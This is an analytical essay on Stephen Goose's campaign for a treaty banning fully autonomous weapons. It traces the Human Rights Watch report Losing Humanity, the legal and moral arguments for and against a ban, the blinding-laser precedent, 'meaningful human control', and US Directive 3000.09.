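# Stephen Goose's campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons

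## Who Stephen Goose is and how the campaign against killer robots began

Stephen Goose is an arms campaigner at Human Rights Watch and one of the founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The campaigners call these weapons "killer robots". Diplomats at the United Nations call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and have agreed on neither a legal definition nor a treaty. In *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) counted 13 years of UN talks without binding rules.

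Goose had worked on weapons treaties for about twenty years before he took up the issue of fully autonomous weapons. According to his Human Rights Watch staff profile, *Stephen Goose*, he was a US congressional staffer and a researcher at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank, before he joined Human Rights Watch in 1993. He headed its Arms Division from 2002 until April 2024, then became arms campaigns director in the Crisis, Conflict, and Arms Division, a title he still held in September 2025.

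He did much of his work through the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found. The coalition and its leader, Jody Williams, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the year governments agreed the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Goose chaired the coalition from that year until 2024. He also created Landmine Monitor, a project in which NGOs around the world check whether states comply with the treaty. According to The Monitor's own account, *Stephen Goose*, NGOs had never before jointly monitored a disarmament or humanitarian law treaty in a sustained way.

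He also worked on the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, the 2003 protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. All except the laser ban dealt with weapons that had already killed and maimed civilians, whereas killer robots did not exist when Goose took up the issue in 2012.

### In, on and out of the loop

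The founding document of the campaign's case is Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report that the organisation published on 19 November 2012 with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. It sorts robotic weapons by what a person still does:

- **Human in the loop.** The robot selects a target and fires only when a person orders it to. The Predator and Reaper drones of the time belonged here, since a human being, often on another continent, decided whether to shoot.
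- **Human on the loop.** The robot selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- **Human out of the loop.** The robot does both with no human input at all.

Human Rights Watch used the term "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose operators supervise them too little to make much difference.

That second part of the definition matters because operators can have the power to override a weapon but almost no chance to use it. One example was C-RAM, a gun system that the United States sent to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator had to confirm the target almost instantly for the gun to work. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch cited, put the time for overruling the machine at half a second and thought few operators would try. People tend to trust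 an automated system even when they have evidence that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Supervision can also fail when one person controls too many machines. In tests in August 2012, a single operator commanded a swarm of drones with a laptop and a military radio, but many experts doubted that one person could oversee dozens or hundreds of them.

So the test is whether the operator has the time and attention to use the override. Human Rights Watch left for further study the question of how much time would be enough.

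Changing a setting can also move a weapon from one category to another. In 2010, South Korea began testing the SGR-1, a stationary sentry gun, along its border with North Korea. The gun detected people by heat and motion, alerted a command centre, and could not fire until a soldier gave the command. But the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had reported in 2007 that the robot also had an automatic mode, in which it could fire without that command.

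Human Rights Watch held that no fully autonomous weapon yet existed, so it had to explain why some existing weapons didn't count. It classed C-RAM and its naval forerunner, the Phalanx, as "automatic" rather than autonomous. The distinction came from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield. An automatic machine runs through a fixed routine in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous one uses its sensors to adjust to open and unpredictable surroundings.

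This works fairly well for a gun that shoots at incoming shells, but less well for the Israeli Harpy. The Harpy, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys the source. Human Rights Watch listed it among precursors in which people still controlled the decision to use lethal force, but that is hard to reconcile with the organization's own description of the weapon.

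### What *Losing Humanity* rested on and what it asked for

Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in Goose's division who also taught at the Harvard clinic, researched and wrote the report with help from two students, and Goose edited it. The arguments are therefore Docherty's work and the position of two institutions. Goose supported them, but quotations from the report are not his own statements.

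Human Rights Watch usually bases its reports on interviews with victims and witnesses. There were none to interview for this report, so Docherty relied on US and British military plans, manufacturers' brochures, press reports, legal commentary and academic books. A 2011 US roadmap for ground robots named full autonomy as the ultimate goal, but the Pentagon's general roadmap for unmanned systems reserved decisions about lethal force for humans "for the foreseeable future".

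Sharkey is the only interviewee named in the notes. He spoke to Human Rights Watch by telephone in September 2012 and then reviewed the report's technical content. He was already a leading opponent of the weapons, and the report relied a good deal on him for its account of what robots could and could not do. Docherty did also set out the views of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thought that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

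Its conclusion was that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law (the laws of war), would remove the check that human compassion places on killing, would make it easier for leaders to go to war, and would leave nobody who could fairly answer for unlawful deaths. Human Rights Watch and the clinic drew four recommendations from this, three of them for states:

- Prohibit the development, production and use of the weapons through an international legally binding instrument, which is the diplomats' term for a treaty or protocol. Because no armed force had yet fielded such a weapon, this would be a preemptive ban.
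- Pass national laws to the same effect, without waiting for the treaty.
- Review any technology that could lead to such weapons, from the very start of its development.

The fourth was for roboticists, who should draw up a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons.

The campaign was urgent because some military and robotics experts expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years, and the British defence ministry had suggested that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. In an interview the day after publication for Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*, Goose said that most roboticists expected the weapons to take at least 10 years and perhaps 20 or 30, though some thought cruder versions could arrive in just a few. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Future of Global Warfare* summarises an article he published that week, in which he argued that the more money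 governments put into the weapons, the more entrenched the weapons would become in military plans and doctrine.

### From New York to London

Others had called for a ban before Human Rights Watch did. Sharkey and three other academics set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and according to *Duck of Minerva*, a blog on international politics, the committee proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010. Williams called for a ban in a journal article in April 2011. *Duck of Minerva* records that in April 2012 the British group Article 36 became the first NGO to suggest an outright ban, though the campaign's own launch statement dates that call to March. Human Rights Watch joined the call later, and the blog judged it the most influential NGO to have done so at that point.

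In their acknowledgments, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic thanked Williams for encouraging them to take up the issue. She later told campaigners that she had come across research on autonomous weapons while writing about drones, had been horrified, and had started talking to NGOs about a campaign like the one against landmines.

On 19 October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity* came out, seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a steering committee. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of its first year lists them as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences. The Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom joined soon afterwards. The campaign launched publicly in London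 on 23 April 2013. Human Rights Watch's profile of Goose dates the campaign's founding to 2012, when the organisations agreed to form the committee, while an older profile by The Monitor dates it to 2013, the year of the public launch.

*Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using the weapons, by treaty and by national law. The coalition had held a conference for NGOs the day before. Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) listed 65 participants from 30 groups, 13 of which had already joined the campaign. The launch statement gives slightly different figures of 60 people from 33 groups.

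Goose's talk at that conference is the best early record of how he saw the campaign's task. He thought campaigners could force governments to set a limit on autonomy before human involvement disappeared altogether, though he did not expect to stop armed forces from moving towards greater autonomy. He planned to use humanitarian disarmament, the approach he knew from work on mines and cluster munitions, which puts the well-being of civilians first and treats campaign groups as partners of willing states. This required a wide coalition of NGOs, a core group of governments to champion the cause, and the support of the International Committee of the Red Cross and UN agencies. He was confident of getting a ban "in the not too distant future", but he was wrong, at least about the timing.

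### Who did what

Three of the campaign's best-known figures worked in the same division of Human Rights Watch, and their statements are easily misattributed to one another. Goose ran the division and spoke for it. In the launch release from Human Rights Watch (2013), he said that fully autonomous weapons "should never be built" and that a human should always be in the loop. Mary Wareham, the division's advocacy director, ran the coalition from day to day. According to the European Leadership Network's *Mary Wareham*, she coordinated it from its inception until March 2021. Statements made in the campaign's name at UN meetings could therefore be hers, as the April statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) was.

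Docherty was the legal author, and she kept working on the subject. A photograph from Human Rights Watch (2026) shows her delivering a statement at the UN talks in Geneva on 1 September 2026. Williams brought the authority of the Nobel prize and much of the moral language, including the launch statement's reference to machines crossing "a fundamental moral line". In the same statement, Goose said more drily that fully autonomous weapons threatened the protection of civilians and compliance with international law, and that governments that wanted a human in the decision should work for international rules.

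The coalition had 13 members in April 2013. It had grown to 54 organisations in 25 countries according to an undated Nobel Women's Initiative page, probably from around 2015. In April 2018 Wareham spoke for more than 60. By October 2026 the coalition had more than 300 members in more than 75 countries, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. The latest total includes academic partners, so it may not be directly comparable with the first, but most of the growth clearly came after 2018. The coalition wanted a comprehensive ban in 2013 and now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

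### The forum in Geneva

In London the campaigners had left open where states should negotiate. In November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss fully autonomous weapons at a meeting of experts in May 2014, though not yet to negotiate.

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its main text restricts no particular weapon, but legally binding protocols added to it each deal with one kind. Protocol IV, for example, bans blinding lasers, and a CCW ban on autonomous weapons would probably be a new protocol. The member states normally hold a Review Conference every five years to examine how the treaty is working and decide what to do next. Between conferences, they can give a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal working group of states. The GGE on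 autonomous weapons has met since 2017. It can discuss and recommend, but it needs a mandate from the member states before it can negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus at every stage, so in practice a single state can block a decision.

The group held its final session under its existing mandate around the start of September 2026 and adopted a report. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations and urged the Review Conference to provide a mandate for them. The conference was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, and Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be "another missed opportunity".

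## The argument for banning the weapons before they are fielded

Goose made his case at length twice in 2015. In January he spoke to a conference of AI researchers in Austin, Texas, and Human Rights Watch published the talk as *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In December Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, printed an article by him alongside a reply from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Much of the wording is the same in both, but Goose changed the order of his arguments. He began the talk with morality, which he called perhaps the most powerful objection, but opened the article with the danger of an arms race, probably because many AI researchers had taken that up in the meantime.

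Some of these readers might one day build the technology, and Goose conceded a good deal to them. He accepted that more autonomy could bring military and even humanitarian benefits. He wanted the ban on research to cover only work that was explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons or could have no other use.

### Machines and the decision to kill

Goose believed that it is wrong to let a machine decide who lives and dies. Compassion often stops people from killing, and a machine has none. He also said that most people he spoke to had "a visceral negative reaction" to the idea.

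The Martens Clause gives that reaction some legal weight. States first put the clause into a Hague treaty of 1899 and later into the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, it protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Goose thought the weapons would probably violate the last two.

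Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, had already disputed this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), his reply to *Losing Humanity*. He read the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law. States have filled most of those gaps since 1899, so he thought it very unlikely that a weapon could satisfy every other rule and still be unlawful under the clause. The campaign answered in Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a gap remains.

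Human Rights Watch cited opinion polls as evidence of public conscience. In a 2013 US survey, 68 percent of respondents with a view opposed the weapons, and so did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel. A 2015 international survey found 56 percent opposed, but it reached only 1,002 people in 54 countries, fewer than twenty per country on average, so it is weak evidence of public conscience worldwide. The Martens Clause gives states a good reason to write a new rule, but it doesn't show that the weapons are already unlawful.

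Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, doubted that there was a clear moral line to cross, and in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* he called the line "fundamentally vague". He wrote that Goose assumes people make every life-and-death decision in war today, whereas a lethal strike results from many decisions, some made by people and some by machines. His example was the film *The Terminator*, in which a defence network called Skynet, not the robot assassin, chooses the victim. By the campaigners' definition, then, the Terminator isn't autonomous, and is more like a missile that needs no guidance after launch.

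Goose had partly answered this when he told the researchers in Austin that definitions and exclusions are the last things states agree on in treaty talks. Wendell Wallach, who has long supported a ban, proposed in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that states first adopt the principle that machines must not make life-and-death decisions about people, and work through the marginal cases afterwards. This would help with the drafting, but it doesn't fully answer Vardi. Goose's moral objection depends on an identifiable decision that a person either makes or hands over. There is such a decision when a sentry gun faces one man, but it is much harder to find in a long chain of sensors, software and staff officers.

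Arkin (2015), who taught at the Georgia Institute of Technology, pointed out that soldiers already kill civilians through atrocity, carelessness and mistakes under stress, and argued that robots might eventually do better. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when unsure of a target. Anger wouldn't cloud its judgment, and it could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. His example was the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Schmitt, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them.

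Arkin did not expect robots ever to behave perfectly. He wanted to confine them to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and to wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. He wanted a moratorium until researchers knew whether the humanitarian benefit was real, and he was open to a ban if that benefit proved unattainable.

Human Rights Watch granted that a machine without fear or anger might have some advantages, but argued that soldiers are also deeply reluctant to kill, and that a dictator with robot troops would not have to fear a mutiny. Schmitt had pointed to Rwanda and the Balkans as examples of what unrestrained human emotion can do. Both are right about how people behave, but neither could compare that behavior with a robot's.

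In a letter to the magazine, Bjarte Østvold, a reader in Oslo, made the better point that Arkin's reasons would equally support putting automatic safeguards on weapons that people control. If software can detect when not to shoot, it can block a soldier's shot. Civilians would then get much of the benefit Arkin hoped for, without anyone giving the machine the power to fire.

An autonomous weapon could still, in some cases, kill fewer civilians than any alternative. For those cases, Human Rights Watch quoted Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who thought that no level of technical competence could justify deploying the weapons if they were morally unacceptable. That position is coherent, but it means accepting some extra civilian deaths so that a human makes the decision. Goose did not discuss this trade-off in either text. It was still in dispute ten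 years later. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic accused the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller of being too optimistic about the technology, and he defended himself in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

### Distinction and proportionality

Goose's legal argument turned mainly on two rules of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. (Goose put this more loosely, as harm that "outweighs" the gain.)

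Goose doubted that a robot could judge a person's intentions. Judging proportionality would be harder still, since a slight change in the facts can change the answer, and the US Air Force had called that judgment "an inherently subjective determination". He acknowledged that nobody could predict what technology might produce many years on, but said there were strong reasons for scepticism.

Schmitt objected that *Losing Humanity* had blurred the difference between an unlawful weapon and the unlawful use of a lawful one. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is lawful even though someone can murder a civilian with it. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could have lawfully fired them at troops in the open desert. Schmitt argued that a robot that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could likewise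 lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert, or operate from a warship on the high seas far from shipping lanes.

Schmitt suggested that people could set the limits for proportionality in advance. A commander might set a very low limit on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying one tank, and the software could then raise it if the weapon found a whole concentration of tanks. He admitted that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future.

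He also thought that *Losing Humanity* had overlooked the rule on precautions in attack. An attacker who can choose between weapons must use the one likely to harm civilians least, if it achieves the same military result at acceptable risk. The law therefore already forbids using an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one would achieve the same result with less harm, and a ban would also prevent its use when it is the less harmful choice.

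Human Rights Watch replied that defenders of cluster munitions had also talked about isolated military targets in the desert, but armed forces then used the weapons widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. It also argued that proportionality depends on conditions at the moment of attack, so a commander who sets a threshold before launch has to guess what those conditions will be.

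Schmitt seems right that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, but Goose was asking for a new treaty, which he would hardly need if existing law already settled the matter. The reply about cluster munitions is a prediction about how armies behave once they own a weapon, and lawful uses in the desert do little to refute it. Technical progress could most easily weaken the doubt about what machines can do, although *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons.

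### Who would answer for an unlawful killing?

Goose argued that it could be difficult to hold anyone responsible for an autonomous robot's actions, whether the operator, superior officer, programmer or manufacturer. He called this the "accountability gap". Docherty worked out the legal argument in *Mind the Gap*, an April 2015 report, and Common Dreams quoted her warning that "no accountability means no deterrence of future crimes".

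A crime usually requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, and a fully autonomous weapon has no state of mind. The commander did not order that killing, and the programmer may not have foreseen it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But if the machine cannot commit a crime, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent. Civil suits would also be difficult because governments, and often their weapons contractors, are immune from claims over wartime acts.

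Schmitt disagreed that no one would be responsible for what the weapon does, because people still program it and decide where to send it. If an operator releases a robot that cannot recognise civilians into an area full of them, the operator and any commander who ordered it both commit the war crime of indiscriminate attack.

Schmitt was mostly discussing attacks that a person could foresee, while Human Rights Watch was chiefly worried about attacks that nobody foresaw. So the accountability gap exists, but it is narrower than "nobody could be held accountable" suggests. The law doesn't require perfection from soldiers either, only reasonable judgment. States could also close part of the gap by making whoever deploys the weapon answerable for what it does, as Wallach proposed for any exceptions to a ban. On its own, the gap is a better argument for a rule about responsibility than for a ban.

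### Proliferation and acting before there is proof

Goose feared that if even one country acquired the weapons, others would feel they had to follow. Repressive governments and armed groups could get them too. Leaders might also go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. In July 2015, more than 1,000 AI specialists signed an open letter that called an arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead.

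The point about soldiers' lives also applies to remotely piloted drones, which keep soldiers out of danger too, and Goose was not trying to ban those. The weapons' low cost makes them spread easily, but it also makes a ban hard to enforce. Paulo Santos, a researcher who had signed the letter, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* that an ordinary robotics laboratory could build a crude autonomous weapon within weeks. He expected a ban to drive the work underground, and preferred regulation.

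Goose argued from experience that a treaty banning a weapon outright stigmatizes it, and that even governments that have not joined tend to comply. His model was the landmine treaty. Stigma might restrain armies and arms manufacturers, but it would do much less to stop an armed group that builds the weapons in a workshop.

Goose argued that states should act before anyone knew how the technology would turn out. He admitted that nobody could prove the problems insoluble, but added that nobody could prove they could be solved either. He invoked the precautionary principle, under which states may act against a serious possible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, so armed forces would have to show that the weapons were safe before fielding them.

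A ban also carries a risk, so uncertainty alone doesn't settle the question. Schmitt thought a ban might deny commanders a means of sparing civilians, and Arkin called it premature for the same reason. But a mistaken ban would be easier to undo than a mistaken decision to field the weapons, which favours Goose's position. He wrote in Communications of the ACM that nobody can "put the genie back in the bottle" once the weapons have spread, whereas states can amend a treaty if the technology turns out well.

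But this argument also supports Arkin's moratorium, which would keep the weapons out of use for now. Arkin and Goose were closer on whether to use the weapons now than the format of their debate suggested. They differed mainly on whether the prohibition should be open to being lifted if research produced good results.

### Why Goose did not want limits on use

Goose opposed proposals from some governments and scholars to allow the weapons only in certain places or for certain missions. He thought such limits would fail under pressure, because countries that had the weapons in their arsenals would be tempted to use them in other ways "during the heat of battle or in dire circumstances". He also argued that limits would make the weapons legitimate, and he expected mass production to follow. He repeated the point in December 2021, when the United States proposed a code of conduct instead of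 a treaty, telling Democracy Now! that a code "presupposes that indeed you will pursue these weapons".

US policy partly supports this worry. As Schmitt describes it, a Pentagon directive of November 2012 allowed human-supervised weapons to select targets only when defending bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, and never to select people. It allowed unsupervised weapons to use only non-lethal force against equipment. These limits are fairly strict, but the Pentagon could go beyond them if three senior officials approved, before development and again before fielding.

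Even supporters of an absolute ban want exceptions. Wallach would exempt defences against incoming missiles and perhaps, later, other weapons that proved useful. A treaty with a growing list of exceptions would start to resemble the regulation that Goose rejected.

### The blinding laser precedent

Goose's main evidence that states can ban a weapon in advance was the CCW's Protocol IV, which the first Review Conference adopted on 13 October 1995. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid lasers for aiming or measuring distance, even if they happen to blind someone. Goose wanted a broader ban for autonomous weapons that would also cover development and production.

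The threat from blinding lasers was imminent at the time. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), China and the United States were developing lasers to injure eyesight, and the Red Cross expected them to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The United States had invested in the technology and at first opposed a ban. It later agreed on condition that the protocol did not restrict its lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. Experts had also warned that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped convince militaries that they would be better off if no one had the weapons than if everyone did. Schmitt adds that states gave up very little, since lasers that dazzle temporarily can generally do the same job.

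Goose believed the same reasons applied to killer robots. He thought that they would pose an unacceptable danger to soldiers and civilians, that they offended public conscience, and that armed forces would be safer if nobody had them.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who also wanted new rules for autonomous weapons, thought this was a poor comparison. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, drawn from her own historical study and one by Sean Watts. The conditions include that the weapon works badly or has substitutes, that armed forces have not yet adopted it, that the ban is narrow, and that others can detect violations. She found that only one condition, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

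States knew exactly what they were giving up with lasers, but autonomy is a general capability that designers can combine with almost any munition, and it is uniquely valuable where people could not survive or react fast enough. Wallach agreed, although he wanted a ban. He called lethal autonomy "a feature set" and noted that a few lines of code might be the only difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one.

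Human Rights Watch had admitted that the weapons formed a much broader class than lasers and could revolutionise warfare, and concluded that a ban was therefore more urgent. That may be so, but Crootof was asking whether states would agree to a ban, and they are less likely to give up a revolutionary weapon than a marginal one. The exemption for range-finders that the United States required in 1995 barely weakened the laser ban, but a similar exemption for every autonomous system that armed forces already value could remove most of what a ban on killer robots would prohibit.

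The laser protocol is also odd in that it bans lasers that blind people but not lasers that burn them to death, as Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out. The article also objects that bans on particular technologies can rest on science that becomes outdated, such as the belief that nothing could ever replace lost sight. The same objection applies to Goose's doubts about what robots can do, but not to his moral argument.

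### Do the weapons already exist?

In December 2021 Democracy Now! asked Goose about a press report that an autonomous weapon had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist. He replied that highly autonomous systems already existed, but that those that remove the human from the loop altogether "do not yet exist". Others had been saying the opposite for years. Crootof titled a 2015 law review article *The Killer Robots Are Here*, and Santos wrote the same year that such weapons were already a reality, though mostly against military objects in unpopulated areas.

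Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The definition Goose gave in Austin is almost the same as the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which expressly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. On a plain reading, both cover the radar-hunting Harpy. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts anti-radiation missiles, some anti-armour weapons, automatic point defences and many loitering munitions as autonomous weapons under a broad definition. Under that definition, a ban would not have been preemptive even in 2015.

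Goose's claim makes more sense for the narrower group of weapons that select human targets in open, unpredictable surroundings without supervision, but even there it has become harder to rely on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes rapid development and deployment of AI in weapons and command systems in recent years. This does not prove that any of these weapons kills people without a human decision, because AI may only suggest a target that an officer then approves. But outsiders would struggle to find out, because the difference may be a setting that only the operators can see, as it reportedly was on the South Korean sentry gun. It is therefore hard to verify a ban or to be sure that the weapons do not exist.

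A ban on autonomous weapons in general would therefore no longer be preemptive, though a ban on unsupervised weapons that search for and attack people might still be, at least until armies field them in large numbers. This weakens the comparison with lasers more than the rest of the case. The moral objection to letting a machine decide who dies still applies after a machine has done so. Goose told the AI researchers in 2015 that without a ban soon "it will be too late", but the landmine and cluster munition treaties, on which he had spent much of his career, both banned weapons that armies had used for decades.

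## Meaningful human control and what the treaty would say

In April 2015 Goose told diplomats in Geneva that they could achieve the ban he wanted by requiring "meaningful human control", which means that a person, not the weapon, in substance decides what to attack and when. Many of them had discussed the idea that week, and by his count two-thirds of the states' opening statements had called for it, or for "effective" or "adequate" control. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, which he delivered, Goose described a ban as a negative obligation (a duty not to do something) and a requirement of meaningful human control as a positive one (a duty to do something), but said "the result is the same."

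This was probably good tactics, since a government wary of a ban could still endorse human control, and Goose could then treat it as halfway to his position. He also wanted to stop anyone from using the phrase to justify "good" fully autonomous weapons, and said it was meant to ensure that such weapons never came into existence.

### When the two duties match

If a treaty defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, then banning those weapons is the same as requiring meaningful human control over every weapon. Goose's claim is true in that case, but only because of how the treaty defines the weapon.

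A requirement for meaningful human control would not amount to a ban on fully autonomous weapons if states set a low standard for "meaningful". They might decide that a commander has enough control once she has chosen an area, a type of target and a time limit. A weapon used this way would meet the requirement even though it would select and attack targets without further human intervention, which is what the campaign had set out to ban. The requirement and the ban would also differ if a treaty openly allowed some autonomous weapons under conditions.

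Goose's ban covered development and production, whereas a duty of control most naturally applies to use. An army could therefore build a weapon with a fully autonomous mode and still comply with the duty by leaving the mode switched off. Goose did not trust armies to leave it off in an emergency.

A 2018 statement to the UN talks, published by Human Rights Watch, called a ban on fully autonomous weapons and a requirement for human control "two sides of the same coin", but only "if the human control is truly meaningful". States disagree about what counts as meaningful control.

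Goose admitted in 2015 that the concept was "not yet defined in a legal way". This didn't worry him much, because in his experience states settle definitions last. The obvious objection is that a government can't promise to give up a weapon that hasn't been defined. Human Rights Watch (2021) itself listed "an unambiguous definition of landmines" among the components critical to the landmine treaty's success.

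States could reasonably begin negotiating without a definition, but they would need a clear one by the time they sign. Everyone negotiating about landmines knew roughly what a landmine was, whereas the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still found no definition of autonomous weapons that states had agreed to use in international forums. Whoever defines "meaningful" human control also decides which weapons the treaty bans, so states that start without a definition would be leaving the main decision until the end.

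### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States used different wording in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. It was the first public policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), required designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon did not define an appropriate level.

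A person may exercise judgment without having control, as when a commander thinks carefully before launching a weapon that she cannot recall. An operator may instead have a stop button but know too little about the target to judge when to press it. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, so very little judgment might be enough in some circumstances. America's allies use similarly flexible phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO.

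The directive put the fewest restrictions on "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, and it allowed them to use lethal force. More autonomous weapons faced the limits described earlier, and the three senior officials who could approve exceptions had to check the weapon's design, testing, training and legality. In cases of "urgent military operational need," the deputy secretary of defense could waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

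Goose welcomed the Pentagon's directive. In a Human Rights Watch news release (2013), he said it showed that "the United States shares our concern" about the danger to civilians. The release also credited the Pentagon with requiring a human "in-the-loop" for lethal decisions. This gave the Pentagon too much credit, because the directive didn't use that phrase and allowed supervised defensive guns to fire without anyone approving each shot.

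Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with the Harvard clinic, called the directive "in effect a moratorium" with waivers. The two organisations were glad that the Pentagon had acknowledged dangers such as coding errors, jamming and enemy decoys, but objected that the policy would expire after ten years at most and that officials could interpret "urgent" need broadly. The rules bound only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which had used armed drones, and they allowed exports. The organisations also found it unclear whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment. Human Rights Watch doubted that any test could reproduce an enemy who keeps changing tactics.

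Its worry about the expiry date proved exaggerated. The Pentagon kept the directive in 2017 with administrative changes and replaced it in January 2023.

### The 2023 revision and the pending rewrite

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the phrase about human judgment but still did not define it. The Pentagon added a flow chart, a working group to advise on reviews, and a requirement that weapons stay within the commander's intended geographic area as well as the intended time frame. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets now required a new review. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the revision imposed no major new limitations.

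Some of the rules became looser. Supervised weapons could now defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels without senior review, which had previously been allowed only for bases and crewed vehicles and vessels. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry one out.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", a word US diplomats had repeatedly objected to in international meetings. An unnamed official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to remove it. Human Rights Watch also argued that a new definition of "unintended engagement" no longer covered unintended harm to civilians near a target. This criticism is weak because the organisation quoted only the first part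 of the definition, and the rest still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

Outsiders can't easily tell how the Pentagon applies the reviews. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the revision.

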